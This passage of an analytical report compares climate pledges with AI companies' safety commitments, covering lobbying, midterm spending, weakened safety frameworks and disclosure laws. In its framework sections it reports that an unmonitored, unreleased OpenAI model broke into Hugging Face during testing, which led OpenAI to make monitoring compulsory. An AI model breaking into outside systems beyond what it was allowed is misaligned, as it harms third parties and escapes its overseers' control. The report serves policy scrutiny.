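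Disclosure sometimes leads to action. After shareholders filed a resolution, the mining company BHP published an audit of its lobby groups in December 2017. It left the World Coal Association the following year. PRI cites the audit as good practice.

Shareholder votes at the two largest American oil companies achieved less. In 2020, 53% of votes at Chevron supported a proposal for a report on whether its lobbying fitted the Paris goals, and in 2021 a similar proposal at ExxonMobil won 64%. The votes were advisory, but both companies then published reports. InfluenceMap still graded both D or lower in its 2023 study. Apparently, shareholders can more easily get a company to describe its lobbying than to change it.

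### Where AI companies have stood

The table shows positions on some of the main AI proposals of 2025 and 2026.

| Proposal | Support for binding rules | Opposition or requests for weaker rules |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote | OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a federal safety agreement |
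| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (Senate removed it from a bill in July 2025) | Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ban | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the ban |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signing | Technology companies had lobbied the governor to scale it back |
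| The FRONTIER Act in Congress (introduced July 2026) | OpenAI backed it in September | Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill of its own |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Mistral signed the code, but a week before it appeared, the company's chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years.

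Trade associations play a similar role in AI. Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners include Google and Amazon, opposed SB 53. Both companies had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which is much of what SB 53 requires. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Incompas, an association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, was lobbying for the ten-year ban on state laws.

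Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently than the other large developers, but its own draft bill, leaked in October 2026, drew strong criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves. The government would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The bill would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim acknowledges that the bill improves on the FRONTIER Act in areas such as security. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

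OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is also hard to interpret. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that the bill would require frontier developers to bring outside evaluators into their work. That would constrain OpenAI. But the version OpenAI backed would also have overridden state frontier AI laws, which could have shielded it from stricter rules.

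### Political spending in the 2026 midterms

Companies, executives and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their backers to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending on House and Senate races at $79 million.

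Two networks dominated, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

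The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected Bores's law.

Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham, who lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Much of this is probably because Democrats had a good year,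 winning control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost.

The donors' aims matter more than their success for judging pledges. Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI while helping to fund a network that had spent millions against an author of a binding safety law. OpenAI's official position was more favourable to regulation than the network's. A company can therefore support a law in its own name while its president pays for a campaign against a legislator who wrote one. The division of labour between TotalEnergies and its trade associations is similar, except that Brockman was spending his own money.

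### Do voluntary pledges hold off binding rules?

Critics suspect that companies make pledges so that governments won't pass laws. The best general evidence that this could work is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019). In its experiments, even modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The experiments show that pledges can reduce demand for laws, but not that any particular company made a pledge for that reason.

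For AI, the clearest evidence of such a motive comes from OpenAI. In March 2025 it openly proposed that the White House create a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would give the government information and access in exchange for relief from state AI bills. The proposal came ten months after the Seoul commitments, however, and doesn't show why OpenAI signed them.

The timing of the White House accord may also suggest that companies wanted to head off regulation. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to set binding standards, arguing that voluntary agreements would keep falling short without them, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Six companies signed the accord thirteen days later. But the accord also followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, which would have given even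 a company that welcomed regulation a reason to act.

If the companies meant their pledges to prevent legislation, they have had limited success. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws within two years of the Seoul summit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress in early December, two of them stronger than any earlier bill. None has passed, and it is impossible to know whether Congress would have acted sooner without the pledges.

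The main rival explanation is that companies accept regulation in principle but object to particular drafts. Anthropic's record partly fits this. In 2024 it asked for changes to an earlier California bill, SB 1047. After legislators made some of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It then endorsed the narrower SB 53. Its own draft bill may also reflect a specific fear. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after the executive branch targeted the company. That would explain why the bill gives courts so much power over the government, but not why it would let evaluators certify themselves.

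A company's response to amendments helps distinguish the two explanations. A company with a sincere objection should support a bill once legislators fix the problem it named, whereas one that wants no binding rules will tend to find new problems. Opposing a bill that would only require what the company has already promised also suggests that it doesn't want binding rules, since a company that keeps its word has little to lose from such a law apart from paperwork and the risk of fines for honest mistakes.

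OpenAI now faces a version of this test because the revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. If OpenAI supports the revised Act, its support in September didn't depend on escaping those laws. If it withdraws its support, its motive will be less clear, because a company can want one set of national rules without wanting weak ones.

A company can also support regulation out of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fears about safety to get rules that would benefit the company. A large developer can afford compliance costs that would hurt a small rival. This argument is weaker for SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

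### What an AI lobbying score would need

InfluenceMap's method can work outside climate policy. Social LobbyMap's *Corporate lobbying influence on human rights legislation* offers a similar database on human rights law, with scores for companies' links to trade associations. Much of the evidence an AI version would need is already public, including letters to legislators, consultation responses and campaign finance records.

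The hardest part would be choosing a benchmark. Governments' own proposals would not provide a single standard, because California wants state safety laws and the Trump administration has tried to override them. When a government rejects the Paris Agreement, InfluenceMap can use the IPCC instead, but AI researchers have no equivalent because the International AI Safety Report doesn't recommend policies.

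The companies' joint pledges could serve as a substitute. For instance, researchers could ask whether a company's position on a bill would make the Seoul promises easier or harder to enforce. This would measure consistency rather than good policy, so a company would not be marked down for opposing a sensible rule on a subject it had made no promises about. But it would show whether companies lobby against what they pledge.

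Researchers would also need to score individual provisions rather than whole bills. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluation, which the Seoul commitments leave optional, so this provision would get a positive score. Its provision stopping states from suspending dangerous models would get a negative score, because Seoul signatories promised not to deploy models whose risks they couldn't control. A single score for the bill could be near zero and hide both positions.

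Finally, the score would have to cover money from executives and investors as well as trade associations. Researchers could treat a super PAC like an association and weight the link by how much of its funding came from the company and its leaders. They should show personal donations separately, because Brockman's gifts don't necessarily represent OpenAI's policy. Even then, the score would miss donations to groups that don't disclose their donors.

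## What happens when companies withdraw pledges or stop talking about them?

Companies retreat from voluntary pledges in four ways. Some go quiet but carry on with the work, some go quiet because they have stopped, some openly weaken the pledge, and some leave the group they made it with. Weakening and leaving are public, so outsiders can at least argue about them. Silence is harder to judge because outsiders can't tell whether the work has stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have openly loosened important safety promises since 2025, both citing what less careful rivals might do, though both have also added safeguards.

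### Why silence is hard to read

Suppose a company pledged in 2021 to halve its emissions by 2030 and reported its progress every year until 2024. Its 2025 report doesn't mention the target. The company may still be replacing its boilers to cut emissions but have stopped talking about it on its lawyers' advice, or it may have cancelled the project. The report would look the same either way, and the word "greenhushing" covers both cases.

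Emissions figures can help show whether a company has cut back its climate work, but only after a delay. A company that cancelled its projects last year may still report falling emissions because of equipment it installed earlier or a cleaner power grid. Spending and staffing figures would reveal the change sooner, but companies seldom publish them in detail for their climate work.

Outsiders have even less information about companies' AI safety work. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know who now does the team's work and how much time they have for it.

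### What the greenhushing surveys found

Most of the numbers come from South Pole, a Swiss consultancy that also sells carbon credits. In 2022 it surveyed 1,200 large companies in 12 countries, all with net-zero targets. The Japan Times (2022) reported that most had set science-based targets for cutting emissions, but 23% did not plan to publicise them. In a later survey of more than 1,400 companies, South Pole (2024) found that in nine of 14 sectors, most companies were deliberately saying less about climate. Capital Monitor reported that 58% of the whole sample planned to say less about their progress towards net zero.

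Some evidence suggests that the work continued. texfash's *Under Cover* reports that three-quarters of the companies in the 2022 survey had increased their net-zero budgets since December 2021, but that figure covers all respondents, not just the quiet ones. South Pole surveyed sustainability managers at companies that had climate targets. A company that had dropped its target and dismissed those managers would not be in the sample, so the surveys could hardly detect companies that had gone quiet because they had given up. NewClimate Institute adds that nobody independently checked the answers and that there is little empirical evidence that greenhushing is a trend.

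Studies that compare companies' words with their actions are more useful, but their findings differ. Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2017) audited 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that the businesses publicised only about 30% of their sustainability practices. By contrast, most of the vanished 2020 targets that Jiang and colleagues could check were heading for failure. Silence is more suspicious when it follows a public promise, because a large company that falls behind on an announced target has an obvious reason to stop mentioning it, whereas a small hotel may see little to gain from advertising its recycling.

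Companies have several reasons to keep quiet. Carrier Management (2022) stresses the fear of greenwashing accusations, and Ecotextile News quotes South Pole listing "media scrutiny, NGO critique and the threat of lawsuits" as possible causes. Politicians have also punished companies for their climate policies. According to the World Economic Forum (2022), Texas banned local entities from doing business with certain financial firms because those firms planned to consider concerns about fossil fuels when investing. A company can protect itself from greenwashing claims by saying only what it can prove, but that would not have helped the firms in Texas, which were punished for policies they really had.

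Silence about climate targets has drawbacks even when companies keep working towards them. Energy Monitor (2022) quotes South Pole's warning that silence makes targets harder to scrutinise and limits what companies learn from each other.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, GFANZ's banking group, in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). A bank's own offices emit little, so the pledge covered emissions from the businesses it financed. Members promised to bring those emissions to net zero by 2050 and to set their first targets, for 2030 or sooner, within 18 months of joining.

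Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. They argued, roughly, that banks that agree to restrict lending to oil and coal companies are behaving like a cartel. Canadian banks left next, according to ESG Dive (2025).

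The Net-Zero Banking Alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). HSBC still left in July, and Barclays left in August. On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on ending the membership structure and keeping only the guidance. UNEP FI (2025) presented this as the best way to keep supporting banks. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities in January, shortly after BlackRock left.

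HSBC and Barclays left the alliance but said they were keeping their 2050 goals, although HSBC had already postponed net zero for its own operations and suppliers from 2030 to 2050. In February 2025, about two months after leaving, Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal for the businesses it finances and its 2030 targets for particular industries. It said that many of the conditions its clients needed for the transition had not come about.

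The closure of the banks' net-zero alliance may have done little harm to the climate. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared lending in Europe by banks with and without net-zero commitments. It found that the committed banks did not cut credit to the high-emitting sectors they had targeted any more than the other banks did. But outsiders lost a common set of deadlines and a single organisation that could say which banks had met them.

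The antitrust allegation was aimed at banks acting together. A bank could keep the same target on its own with much less legal risk. AI developers that agreed with each other to delay dangerous models could face a similar complaint, so they might prefer to make separate promises.

### How AI companies have changed their safety frameworks

The table lists notable changes to safety frameworks and related practices since April 2025. Its judgments about direction are rough, because a change can tighten one thing and loosen another.

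| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Weaker | The wider risk landscape may shift |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moves persuasion risks out of the framework | Weaker | Other policies cover them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds reports on how well its safeguards work | Stronger | These will guide decisions on release |
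| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring its main security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker | The risks at that level don't warrant it |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stronger | Models could change people's beliefs on a large scale |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its implied promise to pause | Weaker | Rivals might not pause, and regulation is lacking |
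| February 2026 | Anthropic | Adds public risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals | Stronger | More transparency and accountability |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the trust that elects some of its directors request outside review of risk reports | Stronger | None given in the changelog |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Shares fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all those with regular clearance | Weaker | Some information is highly sensitive, and the company is growing |
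| August 2026 | OpenAI | Makes a new kind of monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models | Stronger | An unmonitored model had broken into Hugging Face |

The additions are mostly about reporting and monitoring. The most serious cuts are to commitments about what a company will refuse to do, which are the hardest part of a safety framework to honour.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) reports that the 2025 version replaced that limit. OpenAI's leaders now decide whether the safeguards on a highly capable model "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

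The clause about rivals attracted the most attention. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for using it. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". If OpenAI met all four conditions, using the clause would be a modest retreat. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them, and outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement.

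OpenAI's list of changes was also incomplete. It did not mention that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the change, and Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* includes his complaint about the omission. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

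In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This is a substantial expense, and OpenAI had made no joint pledge that required it. In September the company went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

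#### Anthropic

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It also turned the strongest security standard Anthropic had planned, which was meant to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

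Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either.
2. Governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had stalled.
3. The safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to build alone.

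The new policy also argues that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came round to it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old promise was never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have meant a pause. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest statement of what Anthropic will do than a promise it would not keep.

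That is a fair defence of the revision, but a weaker defence of the previous two and a half years, when many people took the promise as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. If Anthropic had made its promise plainly conditional in 2023, it would have earned less trust, but the revision would have done it less damage in 2026.

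Anthropic's starting point has changed too. Under the old policy, it would begin with strong safeguards and lower them if its rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones if its rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. This is like a player in the common-pot game who used to contribute until someone else free-rode but now waits for the others to contribute first, and if every developer waited like this, none would start strengthening its safeguards.

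Anthropic's later conduct complicates this account. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that, based on the models it expected to build, it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Under its current policy, meeting the threshold calls for security projects, closer internal monitoring and outside review, but a delay only in certain competitive situations. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news, so caution did not hurt its share price in this case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

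Anthropic held back its models from general release nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This is not the pause it had promised, since holding back general release need not stop training or internal use. Anthropic can also end it at any time, so outsiders can welcome the restraint but can't rely on it until the company formalises it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company hopes to formalise its recent voluntary steps, which include giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

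#### Promises outside the frameworks

Promises that never appeared in a safety framework are easier to drop. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Google was more open when, in February 2025, it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

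### Making retreat visible

A company should be free to revise a bad promise. Outsiders mainly need to be able to see that it has, and four fairly easy measures would help.

**Version histories.** Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its policy since 2023 with the date it took effect. Many come with a redline, a copy that marks each insertion and deletion. In May 2026 the list had no redline for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) similarly keeps the original wording and deadline of each safety goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. This makes it harder to declare success by quietly lowering the goal. One goal was to build an internal system that found weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and reported success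 in October 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing changes on or before the day they take effect, so it can change a rule without warning. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the first model it applied that standard to. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. This may well be right, but outsiders had little time to question it. A country has to give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement. That is too long for AI, but 30 days' notice before a company weakens a rule seems manageable. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

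A company should list every promise it removes and give a reason for each. This would have caught OpenAI's omission about fine-tuned models and a smaller one at Anthropic, where Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation.

A company's own archive lasts only as long as the company maintains it, but outside registers also keep records of company policies. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, has an entry for the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version that OpenAI has since replaced. ConductAtlas (2026) automatically records edits to company documents, and in July it recorded OpenAI's change to one sentence in a document about the company's compliance with new AI laws.

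These tools compare texts, so they can't detect when a company leaves its promise online but stops the work. Employees and embedded evaluators are better able to notice this. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Williams and Freund suggest that companies also commit to minimum staffing or spending on safety goals, which would give outsiders a number to ask about.

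A register could also flag promises that companies have stopped discussing. It would record each promise in its original words and mark it as kept, weakened, withdrawn or "no recent evidence". If a company published nothing about a promise for a year, the promise's entry would automatically change to "no recent evidence". This label would not show whether the work had stopped, but it would give the company a reason to disclose that.

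## How does voluntary disclosure become law?

Governments usually make a disclosure law by taking a format that many large companies already use, requiring every company above a certain size to use it, and adding a penalty. This took about ten years in climate policy, from an investor questionnaire to the United Kingdom's 2013 mandate, and two years in AI, from the first company safety framework to California's SB 53. Copying an existing format makes a law quicker to write and easier to comply with, but lawmakers also tend to omit whatever the voluntary version left out.

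### From a questionnaire to an accounting standard

In the early 2000s CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental data, began asking the world's largest companies about their emissions on behalf of a few dozen investors. It could not make them answer. Many that answered used the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts emissions into three scopes: a company's own emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2) and those from the rest of its value chain (scope 3). The scopes were therefore in common use before governments required them.

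In 2013 the UK government required listed companies to publish their scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) describes how the government based the rules on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and asked the public whether to add scope 3. About 86% of respondents wanted at least part of it, but most of them were individuals taking part in a campaign by the charity Christian Aid. Among companies, investors and trade associations, only 20% agreed. The government left scope 3 out because of the cost to business. In the year before the mandate, about 60% of the affected companies in the study already disclosed the scope 1 emissions that the law would require, while fewer than 6% disclosed scope 3.

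In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the G20's financial authorities, set up a task force on climate disclosure, chaired by Michael Bloomberg, because it worried that investors were misjudging climate risk. In 2017 the task force recommended that companies report under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It kept the three scopes unchanged, and its main addition was questions about the future, such as how a company's business would fare if governments limited warming to 2°C. CDP reorganised its questionnaire around the same headings in 2018. According to ECGI's *The Real Effect of Harmonizing Climate Disclosures*, this made companies' answers easier to compare without demanding much more information.

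In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board turned the four headings into formal standards. The board belongs to the foundation responsible for the accounting rules that most countries use. Investors and securities regulators had wanted one global baseline instead of several competing ones. The board kept the scopes again but made scope 3 a normal part of the report. A month later, the international association of securities regulators endorsed the standards and asked its 130 members to consider adopting them.

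The standards don't bind any company until a government adopts them. *Beyond the Brussels Effect* (Gadinis and Fregoni, 2025) calls the board's rise "surprising" because many observers had expected the EU's own reporting law to become the global norm. *Climate Disclosure in the Global South* (Lessa and Pargendler, 2025) follows the spread of disclosure rules to Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

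### The EU and the SEC retreat

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive in 2022. It used the same three scopes but required more than most investors had asked for, since companies also had to report how they affected people and the environment. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, the directive covered listed companies and any company that met two of three criteria: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets.

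In February 2026 the EU cut this back, before most of those companies had filed a first report. Only companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover now have to report. *CSRD and Omnibus*, by the consultancy Greenstep, cites estimates that about 80% of the companies previously covered no longer have to report. Large companies that had not yet started will first report in 2028, on their 2027 data, according to Accountancy Europe (2026).

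According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, the stated aim was to make European companies more competitive. The same summary explains that a supplier with fewer than 1,000 employees can now refuse to give a larger customer any information beyond what a voluntary standard contains.

The American federal rule never took effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted it in March 2024 after removing scope 3 from its earlier proposal. Under President Trump, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court but did not repeal it. In July 2025 it asked the court to decide the case anyway. The judges refused that September and put the case on hold until the SEC reconsidered the rule or defended it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

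DLA Piper (2026) reports that the SEC proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rule on 29 May 2026, arguing that the agency had lacked the authority to adopt the rule and that the rule was bad policy. Three weeks earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had sued to stop the rule, had asked the court to strike it down. *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that managers of public pension funds asked the SEC in August to keep the rule because they can't always get the information elsewhere. Investors were still asking for the data more than twenty years after CDP's first letters, but their support was not enough to save the rule.

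Canada's securities regulators paused their plan in April 2025, also over competitiveness, according to the Smith School of Business. New Zealand went ahead with a mandate based on the task force's recommendations, and Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues (2025) found that companies then reported more and did it better.

### California's laws in court

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions in all three scopes every year, using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks every two years, following the task force's recommendations. Each law applies to any American company above its revenue threshold that does business in the state. Ballotpedia's *Ninth Circuit halts California climate-disclosure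 rule* reports that more than 4,000 companies may be covered.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups sued, as Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reports. They argued, among other things, that the state was forcing companies to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, gave each side part of what it wanted. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

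- **Scopes 1 and 2 can go ahead.** They are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, so the court treated them as commercial speech, which a state may regulate more freely. The first reports were due the next day.
- **Scope 3 is probably unconstitutional.** It concerns what other companies do, and the court doubted that estimates based on industry averages were accurate enough to justify compelling them.
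- **SB 261 is probably unconstitutional as a whole.** It makes companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw this as forcing them to give opinions on a politically contested subject.

The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without its scope 3 reporting requirement, and if it can't, California could lose the scope 1 and 2 requirements as well, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

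So far, the court has protected the oldest and most widely used part of the voluntary system and blocked the parts that cover other companies or the future. It also rejected California's claim that the laws were needed to prevent misleading speech. In its view, a company that advertises its green credentials while lobbying against climate laws is not inherently misleading anyone. States may therefore find it hard to justify a disclosure law by citing such inconsistency.

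### Did compulsory disclosure cut emissions?

Most studies find that companies cut emissions by 7–8% when they had to disclose them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) is probably the best-designed of these studies. It uses a difference-in-differences design to study the UK's 2013 mandate, comparing the change in emissions at power plants, factories and other sites owned by companies listed and incorporated in the UK with the change at similar sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe, which the mandate did not cover.

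All these sites already reported verified emissions to the EU's carbon market, so the researchers had good data from before and after the mandate. The British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. This is surprising because the figures for each site were already public, and more than two-thirds of the companies had been answering CDP. Putting a single total in the annual report seems to have made a difference by itself.

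Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found a cut of about 16% under the same mandate. They used companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates rather than verified figures, so the 8% figure is safer to use.

But some of these emissions may only have moved to suppliers. Deng and colleagues compared 321 affected UK companies with 522 other European ones and found that the UK companies' scope 1 and 2 emissions fell, while their suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3%. Their total emissions hardly changed. For example, the imaginary company from the net-zero section emitted 60,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 and 140,000 tonnes in scope 3 in 2019. An 8% cut in its scope 1 and 2 emissions would save 4,800 tonnes, and a 4.3% rise in its scope 3 emissions would add about 6,000.

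Scope 3 estimates are crude, so Deng and colleagues also examined the suppliers' own emissions. These rose at the UK companies' foreign suppliers but fell at their British suppliers, which the mandate also covered. Errors in the scope 3 estimates can't easily explain that pattern. Jouvenot and Krueger found no change in scope 3 emissions, but they studied a narrower group of companies that had chosen to report before the mandate.

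American evidence is similar. Since 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency has required large industrial sites to report their emissions, and it publishes the results. Tomar (2023) found that sites cut emissions by 7.9% after publication, but measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no such effect. Managers apparently used the data to see how they compared with their peers. Tomar notes in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) that owners who often looked up their competitors' financial data cut emissions more.

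NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) examines power plants under the same programme. Emissions fell by more than 7% at large plants but rose by at least 25% at some small plants that were exempt. Some companies owned both kinds, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers looked at whole companies. In September 2025 the agency proposed to reconsider the programme. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law objected that the proposal treated publication as incidental, although Tomar's results suggest that publication is what reduces emissions.

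The widest study, *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (2026), covers mandates in 45 countries between 2000 and 2023. Emissions relative to company size fell by 7.5%, and government mandates worked better than those from stock exchanges. But companies may not comply with a disclosure law. Under the rule examined in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024), only half the companies filed any reports in eight years, and companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file.

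An 8% cut is a good result for a rule that only requires companies to report a number, but it is small compared with the cuts needed to limit climate change. The Science Based Targets initiative asks companies to cut about that much every two years. The studies also suggest that disclosure works best on what the law specifically names, so companies can shift the problem to whatever the law leaves out.

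### How AI safety frameworks became law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the Seoul summit. There, the British and South Korean governments got other companies to promise safety frameworks too. The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, came out in July 2025, and SB 53 followed two months later.

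Each step kept the basic design of the 2023 documents, in which each company sets its own risk thresholds. The laws mainly added penalties for noncompliance and duties to report incidents to the government.

| | EU code of practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act (2025, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
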